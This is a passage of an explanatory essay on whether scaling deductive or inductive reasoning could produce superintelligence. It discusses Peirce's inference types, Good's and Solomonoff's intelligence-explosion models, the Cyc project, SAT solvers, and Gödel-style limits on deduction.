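# Could Scaling Deductive or Inductive Reasoning Systems Yield Superintelligence?

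## What is the claim, and what do deduction and induction mean?

Since the 1960s, researchers and philosophers have argued about whether a machine could become more intelligent than any human simply by reasoning on a very large scale. The argument mostly concerns two kinds of reasoning, deduction and induction. Deduction derives what must be true if its premises are true, as in a mathematical proof. Induction generalises from observed cases to unobserved ones, as when someone who has seen a bus come late every Monday expects it to be late next Monday. Supporters of scaling hold that thinking is fundamentally drawing conclusions, which computers can do, so a computer with enough processing power would out-think people. Critics answer that deduction cannot go beyond its premises or induction beyond its data, so either kind of machine would only rearrange what its makers had given it and would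 fail at the first truly new event.

### One urn, three inferences

Until about 1865 logicians sorted arguments into two classes, the necessary and the probable. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce then split the second class in two. Peirce (1878), in *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis*, built arguments from a rule, a case and a result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Charles Sanders Peirce* uses an example about an urn of balls to show how rearranging these three statements produces all three kinds of inference.

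In deduction, someone who knows that all the balls in an urn are red concludes that any handful taken from it must be red. In induction, someone who doesn't know what the urn holds draws a random handful, sees that it is red, and concludes that all the balls in the urn are red. For Peirce, induction meant, at its core, arguing from a sample to the population behind it. In abduction, someone who knows that the urn holds only red balls sees some red balls on a table nearby and guesses that they probably came from the urn. The guess would explain the balls on the table, but they could have come from anywhere.

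Deduction is safe and, in one sense, uninformative for the same reason. If the urn holds ten balls, each red or white, the premise that all ten are red leaves exactly one possible arrangement. The conclusion that four particular balls are red is true in that arrangement, so it rules out nothing more. In general, an inference is deductive when its conclusion holds in every situation where its premises hold. The conclusion therefore cannot be false if the premises are true, and it cannot rule out any situation the premises left open.

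Induction, unlike deduction, reaches conclusions that go beyond the evidence. Suppose four balls drawn from an urn of ten are all red. Each of the remaining six could be either colour, so 2⁶ = 64 arrangements fit the evidence. The conclusion "all ten are red" adds to the evidence by ruling out 63 of these arrangements, and it is wrong if any of those 63 is the actual one.

Philosophers call induction and abduction ampliative because their conclusions go beyond the information in their premises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Abduction* (2011), induction appeals only to observed frequencies, while abduction appeals to how well a hypothesis explains the facts. The two can be hard to tell apart, because the same data can lead to the same conclusion either way. Someone who has seen many grey elephants and no others may conclude that all elephants are grey from the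 count alone, or because universal greyness would best explain the sightings.

A reasoner may also have to withdraw an ampliative conclusion when a new premise is added, which never happens with a deduction. In the encyclopedia's example, Tim and Harry ended their friendship after a terrible row, but someone has just seen them jogging together, so presumably they made up. We then learn that they are former business partners who still have money matters to settle. The inference no longer holds, although nothing in the first report was false.

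"Abduction" has two meanings in the literature. Peirce used it for coming up with a hypothesis, whereas most philosophers now use it for deciding which hypothesis to believe. The older meaning matters more to the dispute about machines, because a system must come up with explanations before it can decide between them.

A system's knowledge base is everything it reasons from. In a rule-based program, that means axioms and facts that people typed in by hand, while in a learned model it means the training data.

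### What counts as superintelligence

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from creative work in science to wisdom and dealing with people. Most writers now use the definition from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an intellect that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest". The 1998 paper explicitly excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

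Researchers at Google DeepMind have since proposed a much higher standard for superintelligence. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and does so in a tenth of the time or less. The experts can use only the technology of 2010. Without some such limit, humans could match any machine by first building a superintelligence and then giving it the problem. The paper sets a much lower standard for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which has to perform roughly as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks.

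Superintelligence requires breadth as well as high ability. AlphaGo is better than any human at the board game Go, and AlphaFold at predicting the shapes of proteins. Genewein and colleagues don't count either as superintelligence, because each is superhuman in only one domain. They also note that AI systems have since found faster algorithms for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. That is good evidence of machine skill at designing algorithms, but rather weak evidence about how the same systems would negotiate a treaty.

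### The argument for scaling

Set out as premises, the case for scaling is short.

1. Intelligence is inference. Solving a problem, making a plan and designing a machine all come down to drawing conclusions from what one knows.
2. Machines can carry out inference.
3. More compute, meaning more calculation, gives more inference.
4. Therefore a machine with enough compute would have a superhuman mind.

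Premise 1 has a deductive version, in which thinking means proving things from a body of facts, and an inductive version, in which it means predicting from data. A critic in the journal Glass Bead calls these positions deductivism and inductivism. Each is the belief that one method alone is enough for knowledge or for a mind. The critic's examples of inductivists include the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, the AI theorist Marcus Hutter, who equates general intelligence with compressing data, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

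Premise 3 is ambiguous. Doubling the compute may produce twice as many conclusions, or the same conclusions in half the time, but the conclusions need not be better. For example, a program that lists legal chess moves twice as fast is no better at strategy. To reach the argument's conclusion, a supporter of scaling must also assume that a superhuman mind differs from an ordinary one in how much it infers, not in what it chooses to infer or the material it infers from.

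Chess also gives some reason to grant that assumption. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) pointed out that many ideas that require imagination from an amateur are routine for a master. He concluded that a large part of imagination in chess reduces to routine, and thought that similar comments applied to other kinds of thinking. If he was right, much of what looks like insight is inference that somebody has already done many times, and a fast machine can do it too.

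### Good and Solomonoff

Good also gave the wider idea its classic form. His ultraintelligent machine can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. He came closest to premise 3 in a remark about price, which he didn't support with a calculation. He wrote that a machine with ordinary human abilities would be uneconomical, but that if anyone could build it, one costing twice as much could probably be ultraintelligent.

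Good defined reasoning as logic plus probability, which covers both deduction and induction. He expected a large artificial neural net to work closely with an ordinary computer that handled the more formal operations. He suspected that natural language, more than formal logic, is essential to scientific imagination. A person learns at most ten million statements in a lifetime, and computers of the early 1960s could already store that many, so he was less worried about storing knowledge than about finding the right statement at the right moment.

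Twenty years later Solomonoff put the explosion into equations. He had already invented what is now known as Solomonoff induction, which predicts by weighting every program consistent with the data, shorter programs more heavily. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, asked what happens once machines join the research that makes computers cheaper. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, x the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Both c and x equal 1 at the starting point, when hardware equivalent to the whole human community costs 100 million dollars. Then:

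dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Money buys researchers, in other words, and researchers make computing cheaper. Solomonoff took the cost of computing to halve every four years with the community at its human size, which fixes A at (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating gives x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/2R, and putting that back into the first gives:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

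The growth rate of c now depends on the square of c. Unlike exponential growth, this kind of growth, which mathematicians call hyperbolic, reaches infinity in a finite time. With R = 0.1, or ten million dollars a year, that takes about 11 years. With R = 1 it takes less than five years, and with R = 0.01 a little over 21, so cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, and instead predicted a research community at least a hundred times the size of the human one.

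The philosopher David Thorstad finds even this far too generous. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he argues that hyperbolic growth is a very strong assumption and that trends of that shape tend to flatten. A well-known model from 1960, for example, extrapolated world population to infinity in 2026. Bottlenecks also limit growth. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the rest cannot, the whole gets at most ten times faster. His best evidence comes from the chip industry, where research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Companies sustained Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years, only by adding labour and capital.

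That record counts against Solomonoff's second equation. If the rate of improvement were proportional to the number of researchers, a huge rise in research effort should have made chips improve far faster, but they only kept improving at the old pace. However, his assumption that the cost of computing would halve every four years was too cautious. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year over six decades, doubling roughly every 20 months. The argument for scaling also doesn't need progress to become infinite. Thorstad himself accepts that falling research productivity may not severely threaten progress a short way beyond present knowledge, and superintelligence, at least as Bostrom defines it, might lie within that distance.

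Solomonoff thought the main bottleneck was the lack of a general theory of problem solving, not compute. Such a theory would have to cover how to devise new concepts, and he thought it might take anywhere from one year to fifty. He was wary of expert systems, which are programs that reason from many facts and rules about one field. They imitate conscious thought, and he suspected that much of the interesting work in human thinking is unconscious and works differently. Japan's "fifth generation" project of the 1980s was, as Solomonoff described it, an attempt to put a large number of expert systems into a very large, very fast computer. That is about as close as anyone came to the scaling argument in its deductive form.

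Bostrom similarly distinguished computing power from method in 1998. He estimated the brain's processing power at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second and expected supercomputers to reach that range between 2004 and 2024. Yet he doubted that CYC, a huge knowledge base entered by hand and attached to an inference engine, would persuade any sceptic that superintelligence was near, and he looked instead to systems that learn. So these forecasters held a conditional version of premise 3, that more compute gives more intelligence once somebody has the right method.

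### Two objections that travel together

Critics tend to conflate the complaint that a machine's inferences are limited by its knowledge base with the complaint that inference cannot anticipate a novel future. For deduction, the first complaint is the counting argument about the urn. For induction, it is the looser claim that generalising from data can only yield more of what the data already contain.

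A deduction can predict a new event even though its conclusion follows entirely from its premises. For example, an astronomer can use old observations and Newton's laws to derive an alignment of planets that nobody has ever witnessed. Adding new information also doesn't ensure that a system can predict new events. A system with live sensors adds to its knowledge base every second and may still fail to predict a revolution that starts tomorrow.

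The critic in Glass Bead makes the strongest version of the second complaint, which goes back to the philosopher David Hume. The critic argues that justifying a step from the observed to the unobserved requires an inference that both adds content and guarantees truth, and that no such inference exists. Claiming only that a conclusion is probable does not help, because that still assumes past frequencies will hold. The critic concludes that we can have no inductive knowledge of the future, not even uncertain knowledge.

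Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) make a biological version of the argument in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*. They argue that nobody can list in advance all the uses an organism might find for an object, so no algorithm can handle such uses, and only organisms can exploit new ones. It is plausible that no such list can be made, but the conclusion about algorithms is harder to accept, because an algorithm doesn't need a list of its own outputs. A short program can print sentences that its author never thought of. They would need to establish the stronger claim that no search over possibilities, however general its terms, could reach the new use.

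Good discussed the same difficulty in 1965 and treated it as a statistical problem. He wrote that estimating "the probabilities of events that have never occurred" was among the main difficulties in modelling recall. He thought it relevant to intelligence because people sometimes define intelligence as the ability to adapt to new circumstances. He expected progress to draw on every method that actuaries and other statisticians had devised. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is over whether unprecedented events pose a hard estimation problem, as Good thought, or one that cannot be solved.

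Hume's argument applies to people as well as machines. A superintelligence only has to outperform humans, and Genewein and colleagues say it would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. The second complaint therefore rules out superintelligence only if humans have a way of handling novelty that machines lack. Roli and his co-authors say that organisms in general have one, and the computer scientist Erik Larson argued for abduction in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

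Most of the systems that prompt talk of superintelligence today mix kinds of inference. A large language model gets its abilities inductively, by learning to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus during pretraining. The same model may then write a mathematical proof, which is deduction, and if the proof is formal, a proof assistant such as Lean can check every step. The model will also offer a hypothesis if asked why a program keeps crashing. As the grey elephants show, nobody can tell from a conclusion alone which kind of inference produced it. A theorem about what pure deduction cannot do may therefore have little bearing on a model that guesses a lemma from experience and then proves it. But until somebody proves or tests the guess, it is only as reliable as the generalisation behind it.

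## What happened when rule-based systems were scaled up?

Researchers tried the deductive version of the scaling argument first. From the 1950s to the 1980s much of the field built symbolic systems. A symbolic system stores facts and rules as statements in a formal language, and a separate program, the inference engine, combines them to derive new statements. A very small one might hold three facts about a house:

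- The pump is in the cellar.
- The pump is electric.
- The cellar has no power.

It might also hold two rules:

- Rule A: if x is electric, x is in y, and y has no power, then x is stopped.
- Rule B: if x is stopped and x is in y, then y will flood.

The engine looks for values of x and y that make a rule's conditions match the stored facts. With the pump as x and the cellar as y, all three conditions of rule A hold, so the engine adds a fourth fact, that the pump is stopped. Rule B now applies too, so the engine adds that the cellar will flood. Programmers call this forward chaining. Backward chaining starts from a question, such as whether the cellar will flood, and searches for rules that would answer it, then for facts that satisfy those rules' conditions.

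Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote some of the earliest rule-based programs. Their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, defined a physical symbol system as a set of physical patterns, called symbols, that combine into expressions, together with processes that create and change those expressions. An expression can stand for an object or for a process that the system can carry out. In their physical symbol system hypothesis, they proposed that such a system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. The scaling argument needs the means to be sufficient, but not necessary. Even if they are sufficient, this implies only that some arrangement of symbols would be intelligent, not that a bigger version of an existing program would be.

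### Ten choices, twenty steps

Newell and Simon also saw the main obstacle, which is that the number of possible lines of reasoning grows exponentially with their length. If ten rules could apply at every step and the solution were twenty steps away, there would be 10²⁰ paths. A computer that checks a billion paths a second would need 10¹¹ seconds, or more than 3,000 years, to check them all.

Suppose a problem takes twenty steps, with ten choices at each step. A computer that checks a billion paths per second would need about 3,000 years to check all 10²⁰ paths. A computer a thousand times faster would need about three years, but a problem of twenty-three steps would again take it about 3,000 years. With b choices at each step, multiplying the compute by k extends the search by log k / log b steps, so a millionfold increase adds six steps when b is ten. Reducing the number of choices helps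 far more. If some piece of knowledge rules out eight of the ten options at each step, the twenty-step problem has only 2²⁰ paths, about a million, and the original computer can check them in a thousandth of a second.

Dendral, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, shows the same effect in chemistry. Computer scientists Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a co-author of Dendral, describe a typical problem in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987). For the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, the limits of three-dimensional space allow 42,867,912 structures. The number of bonds each atom can form cuts that to 14.7 million, and rules of thumb about mass spectra cut it to 1.3 million. General chemical principles remove relatively few more. Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance data then leave only one.

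Lenat and Feigenbaum remark that a machine with 43 million processors could have produced the same speed-up, but that asking the chemists was easier. Faster hardware divides the work by a constant, whereas knowledge may reduce the exponent. They made an exception for tasks with a fixed standard, such as beating every human at chess, where a large enough constant might be sufficient. Ten years later, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining about 200 million positions a second.

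### Expert systems

The successors of Dendral, an early expert system, had very simple inference engines. Mycin, which diagnosed bacterial infections, chained backward through every relevant rule, and R1, which configured computers, chained forward. According to Lenat and Feigenbaum, 50 to 1,000 rules were enough for competent performance on many useful tasks, and roughly doubling that number brought performance close to expert level. By 1987 there were thousands of expert systems in fields from geology to finance.

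R1, later renamed XCON, was the best-known commercial success. John McDermott wrote it for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which used it from the early 1980s to check that each customer's order contained the right parts and to work out how they fitted together. In 1989 Virginia Barker and Dennis O'Connor of DEC estimated the net return from XCON and its companion programs at more than 40 million dollars a year. This is the company's own figure, though DEC had good reason to drop a program that lost money. DEC's engineers had to revise around half of XCON's several thousand rules every year because the company's products kept changing.

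The two rules about the pump illustrate a problem that also occurred elsewhere. If an electric toaster is in an attic without power, the rules predict that the attic will flood. Rule B worked only because the knowledge base contained no appliance other than the pump. A programmer can restrict the rule to pumps, but it will still predict a flood in dry weather, and somebody has to think of each such case.

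Lenat and Feigenbaum called this weakness brittleness. Their example was a program for skin diseases that might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body. John McCarthy, who had helped found the field, gave a more worrying example in 1984. Mycin, which had no description of how an illness unfolds over time, would prescribe two weeks of tetracycline for cholera. This would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would die long before the course ended.

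Joining many expert systems didn't help, because each relied on its own simplifications. If someone accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine, factory workers see that the machine can still mill large parts, but small ones might fall through. A typical scheduling program treats the machine as a single object and has no way to represent the hole.

### Cyc

Lenat's remedy came from experience with two of his earlier programs. AM began with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It produced hundreds of surprising results, then stopped finding more. Its successor, Eurisko, could also invent new rules of thumb, and ran for several thousand hours of processor time in half a dozen fields. Lenat concluded that the program was limited by its lack of the ordinary knowledge on which new learning builds, rather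 than by processor time, as he had expected.

In 1984 he therefore began Cyc, a knowledge base meant to cover common sense as a whole. In their 1987 paper he and Feigenbaum predicted three stages:

1. People would enter knowledge by hand. Fewer than a million entries, each describing one concept, would take about a decade, two centuries of working time and 50 million dollars.
2. The system would then contain enough to learn faster by reading than its staff could type. About ten years of reading would bring it to human breadth and depth of knowledge.
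3. Beyond the frontier of human knowledge, it would have to learn by carrying out its own research.

They claimed only a "moderate basis" for this programme. The profile *Doug Lenat* quotes Lenat asking how many people ever have a 2–10% chance of dramatically affecting how the world works.

Lenat's staff went through encyclopaedia articles and wrote down what the writer of each sentence had assumed readers already knew. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) gives examples: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, whereas half a table isn't a table. He reported that 100 person-years of work had by then produced about a million such statements, covering roughly 100,000 concepts.

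Lenat's fullest late account of the project is *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), written with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. The paper shows how the engine infers that a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. The knowledge base holds statements such as "people love their children" and "when something makes you happy, you smile". The engine provisionally adds the statement that the person isn't smiling and combines statements in pairs until it reaches a contradiction. It then rejects the added statement, and the steps that led to the contradiction serve as the explanation.

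The logic is valid, but the premise that parents love their children is only generally true, so Lenat and Marcus call the result a strong argument rather than a proof. This uncertainty grows in longer arguments, and they say that Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps. If each step held 99% of the time, independently of the others, all hundred would hold only 37% of the time.

Deduction saved Cyc's staff a great deal of typing. They would have needed about 100 million statements to record that each of the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing is not any of the others (that a moose is not a mouse, for example). They replaced these with one rule, that two groups in the biological classification have no members in common unless one contains the other. From its stored statements, Cyc could derive tens of billions of new ones in a single step, and trillions of trillions in a few more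 steps.

Cyc's growth also made reasoning difficult. Its language can express statements about other statements, such as what one government wants another to believe, and its general theorem prover could in principle work with all of them. Cyc used the prover as a last resort for hard questions, but it ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row. Lenat's team quietly switched it off around 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

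Cyc relied on more than 1,100 specialised reasoning modules. One stores chains of locations in advance, so it can look up in one step whether Austin is in the Milky Way. Another balances chemical equations. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the staff showed its reasoning to human experts, asked how they reached the answer in fewer steps, and often wrote another module, so people were supplying Cyc's shortcuts as well as its facts.

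The hand-coding took four decades instead of the forecast one, and 2,000 person-years instead of 200. Lenat and Marcus put the result at tens of millions of statements, and PlanetKR's obituary *Douglas B. Lenat* gives more than 25 million rules. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the million entries in the forecast, since one entry could hold many statements. *Knowledge Graphs on the Web* (Heist, Hertling and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimated total cost of $120 million, or $2 to $6 per statement.

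Cyc never reached the second stage. In 2005 it could generate questions for its staff from what it already contained, and Lenat still hoped that it would one day read unassisted. He told MIT Technology Review, for *Cycorp* (2005), that it could easily take another two decades before countless other programs ran on top of a much larger Cyc. In 2023, people were still checking every statement by hand. Lenat and Marcus judged Cyc worse than ChatGPT at understanding English and proposed using language models to draft new statements for it. When they tried this with GPT-3, an early model, on a sentence about touching a blue object in Paris, the draft mistakenly stated that the date did the touching.

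Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* lists the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among Cyc's paying users. For a project with the clinic, Cyc took statistical links between patients' genetic mutations and their diseases, most of them noise, and searched for a chain of causes that could explain each one. One such chain ran from a mutation through a protein to early osteoporosis. From it, Cyc deduced that patients would also have slightly raised levels of vitamin D, which researchers could check in their records. Lenat and Marcus report that starting from statistical links was exponentially faster than having Cyc look for plausible causes unguided.

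Other researchers made little use of Cyc. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes its reception outside Lenat's company as lukewarm and suggests that its closed, proprietary nature may be the reason. Less ambitious collections grew much larger. In the comparison by Heist and colleagues, OpenCyc, a free version available until 2017, held 2.2 million statements, while Wikidata held 732 million. Volunteers edit Wikidata, which also imports whole library catalogues. However, its statements are logically much simpler than Cyc's, and few of them cover everyday common sense.

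### Dreyfus and the frame problem

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been predicting trouble of this kind since the 1960s. In his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, he attacked the assumption that everything people know can be stated as explicit facts and rules. He argued that much of it is skill, such as standing at the right distance from someone in conversation. Anyone who applies a rule must also first recognise that the situation calls for it. If that takes a second rule, applying the second takes a third, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought people escape this regress because they have bodies and needs and are already involved in a situation, so some things matter to them and others don't.

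In 1969, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had described a problem in formal logic related to this one and named it the frame problem. Suppose someone carries the pump to the garage. A rule about carrying things can state that the pump is now in the garage, but logic alone doesn't settle whether the pump is still electric or whether the cellar still has no power. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 properties, a programmer might need up to 100,000 extra statements, nearly all of them to record that an action leaves a property unchanged.

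Logicians have largely solved this narrow version. In 1991 Raymond Reiter showed that about one statement per property is enough: the property holds after an action if the action brought it about, or if it held before and the action didn't end it. That reduces 100,000 statements to about 1,000. But a programmer still has to list which actions affect which properties, and the list for an ordinary house has no obvious end. Moving the pump could flood the cellar, pull a cable loose or wake the baby. Philosophers also use "frame problem" for the wider puzzle of how a reasoner can ignore what is irrelevant without first examining it.

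Lenat and Feigenbaum treated such objections of principle as engineering problems. They replied that a program needn't walk or feel as long as it contains descriptions of walking and feeling detailed enough for it to reason about people who do. Cyc handled exceptions by treating almost every rule as true only by default. It also sorted statements into contexts, about 10,000 of them named, so that the same question could have different answers in *Star Wars* and in the real world. To handle change over time, Lenat and Marcus want a system to estimate how long each fact will last. For example, someone who owns a house today will probably still own it in three years, but a divorce makes that less likely.

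These devices answer part of the objection, but the system still has to work out which context a question belongs to and which events interrupt which facts, and Cyc's staff had to write rules for that too. This looks much like Dreyfus's regress, although in practice the staff stopped wherever they judged the answers good enough. The long delay doesn't prove him right, since a project can miss its deadline and still be possible. He had also scorned chess programs in 1965, and one beat him two years later. His argument is also about knowledge that people write out as sentences. A learned model follows exact rules too, but they are rules for arithmetic on numbers that nobody wrote down.

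### Where deduction did scale

Deduction has scaled very well on problems that people can state completely. A SAT solver takes a formula of true-or-false variables and looks for values that make the formula true. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible combinations of values, yet engineers routinely use solvers on formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables, for example to check chip designs.

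Since the late 1990s, the main technique has been to learn from dead ends. The solver tries a value, works out everything that follows, and repeats this until two requirements conflict. It then deduces which few choices caused the conflict and adds a statement that forbids that combination. One such statement can eliminate a vast number of other paths that contain the same mistake. The solver generates these statements without human input, and each follows strictly from the original formula.

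In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used this approach on the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. The problem is whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. Each such triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, gives the solver two conditions, that at least one of the numbers is red and that at least one is blue. Heule and his colleagues found a valid colouring of the numbers from 1 to 7,824 and proved that none exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,825.

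There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to colour those numbers, a number with 2,356 digits. The solver finished in about two days on 800 processor cores, and the proof ran to almost 200 terabytes. No human could read it, but a simple program could check every step, much as Lean checks many of the AI proofs of 2026. Even here, the researchers had to design special rules of thumb for splitting the problem into about a million smaller ones, because brute speed wasn't enough.

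The record is strong evidence against building a mind from hand-written knowledge, but it doesn't refute deduction itself. Cyc was also only one project under one leader, and it tested hand-written knowledge more than it tested the effect of more compute. Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc answers common-sense questions almost instantly on an ordinary laptop. Nobody seems to have run it with as much compute as the largest learned models use, though because the search grows exponentially, there is little reason to think that more compute alone would have rescued its theorem prover.

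Better sources of knowledge might have removed the need to type it in, but common-sense rules, unlike those for Pythagorean triples, would still have had exceptions. Parents usually love their children, for example, but not always. To reason with such rules, Cyc, the largest attempt to build common sense out of logic, had to weigh arguments for and against a conclusion and withdraw it when new facts came in. Strict deduction does neither, so Cyc was not purely deductive.

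## Can deduction reach anything that its premises do not already contain?

The definition of a Pythagorean triple had always determined whether a valid colouring of the numbers from 1 to 7,825 exists, but nobody knew the answer before 2016. A critic of the deductive scaling argument could reply that the solver discovered nothing because it only derived what the definition already contained, and that a larger computer would only derive more of these consequences.

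### The scandal of deduction

The critic can quantify this claim with a measure that the logicians Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap proposed in the early 1950s, which defines the information in a statement by the possibilities it rules out. If all possibilities are equally likely, a statement that is true in a fraction p of them carries −log₂ p bits. For the urn of ten red or white balls, "all ten are red" is true in one of 1,024 arrangements, so it carries 10 bits. "The first four are red" carries 4 bits, but someone who already knows that all ten are red learns 0 bits from it. By this measure, a valid conclusion adds 0 bits for anyone who has accepted its premises, so all the theorems of mathematics together add no information to the axioms.

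The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this the scandal of deduction. Philosophers already called their failure to justify induction a scandal, and he thought logicians had an equally embarrassing problem. If deduction yields no information, it is hard to see why anyone finds it difficult or useful. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) mentions this problem alongside another odd result of the same measure, which rates a contradiction as the most informative statement of all because it is true in no possible arrangement.

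The score of zero assumes that the reasoner already knows every consequence of what they know. Logicians call this logical omniscience, and no person or computer has it. Hintikka's own logic of knowledge, from 1962, implies it by treating a person as knowing whatever is true in every situation compatible with what they know. A logically omniscient beginner who had just learned the rules of chess would know whether White can force a win.

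Arithmetic provides a clearer case. Mathematicians had known since 1876 that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime, but they did not know its factors. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. He reportedly said the search took him "three years of Sundays", though anyone can check the multiplication by hand in a few minutes. Yet Bar-Hillel and Carnap's measure assigns zero information to Cole's result.

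Hintikka tried to repair the measure by keeping a possibility open until the reasoner has done the work of showing that it is contradictory. A deduction can then add what he called surface information. He tied the amount of work to how many objects the reasoner has to consider at once, as when a proof in geometry needs an extra line in the diagram. In 2009 Marcello D'Agostino and Luciano Floridi objected that reasoning about plain true-or-false variables, which is all that SAT solvers do, never brings in new objects and would therefore still count as uninformative.

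### Gödel and Chaitin

Even unlimited compute would not let a system prove every truth. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, applies to any theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. If such a theory is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation, there is some statement of arithmetic that it can neither prove nor refute.

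Gödel gave every formula and proof a number, which turned claims about proofs into claims about numbers. He then constructed a sentence, called G, that is true exactly if the theory contains no proof of G. If the theory did prove G, G would be false. The theory could also prove that this proof exists, so it would prove the negation of G and be inconsistent. A consistent theory therefore has no proof of G, which makes G true. John Barkley Rosser later adjusted the sentence so that consistency alone also rules out a disproof.

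Gregory Chaitin proved a related limit using Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given string. He showed that if a consistent theory's axioms and rules fit into a program of N bits, the theory cannot prove that any particular string has complexity above about N plus a constant.

To see why, imagine a program that goes through the theory's proofs in order until it finds one showing that some string has complexity above L, and then prints that string. The program needs N bits for the theory, about log₂ L bits to write down L, and a fixed number of bits for the rest. If L is well above that total, the program is shorter than L bits, yet it prints a string proved to have complexity above L. A consistent theory can't contain such a proof.

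Strings of high complexity are nevertheless extremely common. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs shorter than n − 20 bits, so fewer than one in a million strings of n bits can have a description that short. If you toss a coin a million times and write down the results, the string almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits. The usual axioms of mathematics fit into a far shorter program, so deduction from them cannot prove that the string is this complex, even though a probabilistic argument gives us good reason to believe it.

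A theory can prove theorems far more complex than itself. Elementary arithmetic, for example, can prove "s = s" for every string s, including the million coin tosses, and such a theorem is at least as complex as s. This contradicts the literal form of a conjecture that Brcic and Yampolskiy report, which says that a theory's theorems cannot be significantly more complex than the theory itself. The list of all theorems is still simple, because a short program can generate it. But picking out one particular theorem may take far more information than the axioms contain, much as a short program can print every possible book without helping anyone find a good one.

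Both theorems apply to anything whose provable statements a program could list. If a program could list everything that human mathematicians will ever prove, the same limits apply to them. Nobody has proved that a particular string of a million coin tosses is complex, either. The theorems don't identify which famous problems are out of reach. The usual axioms cannot settle the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the sizes of infinite sets, and human mathematicians haven't settled it by other means. Some of them had wondered whether the Riemann hypothesis might be unprovable too, until somebody proved it in November 2026.

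### Lucas and Penrose

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows that people are superior to machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. They consider any machine that is supposed to match a human mathematician, and treat everything it would assert as the theorems of a theory. If the theory is consistent, the machine cannot prove the theory's sentence G, but a human who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true. Since this works for every machine, they conclude that the human mind is not a machine.

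The standard reply, which Hilary Putnam had already made in 1960, is that the human has shown only that G is true if the theory is consistent. The machine can prove this too. To conclude that G is true, somebody has to know that the theory is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency. People are confident that elementary arithmetic is consistent, but they would not be as confident about a program complex enough to reproduce a mathematician's entire output. Even Gottlob Frege, an exceptionally careful logician, built arithmetic on axioms that seemed safe to him until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them in 1902.

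Penrose offered a second version. Suppose a mathematician hypothesises that she is a certain machine. Because she trusts her own proofs, she must conclude that the machine is consistent and therefore that its G is true, which the machine could not have concluded. David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the problem comes from her certainty that she is sound, because any reasoner with that certainty runs into a contradiction even without supposing that she is a machine. Gödel himself concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are problems in arithmetic that no human could ever solve.

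The argument also applies only to a machine that never contradicts itself. Language models and mathematicians both make mistakes in proofs and sometimes correct them, so Gödel's theorem doesn't apply directly to everything they assert. Alan Turing made this point in 1947: "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent."

### What a limited reasoner gains

If no actual reasoner is logically omniscient, the critic's measure of information is the wrong one for comparing actual reasoners. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure that takes limited compute into account. Anyone can describe a body of data in two parts: a program that captures its regularities, and a record of whatever the program fails to predict. Among all programs P that finish within a fixed time limit, choose the one that minimises this total:

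length of P + average of log₂(1/P(x))

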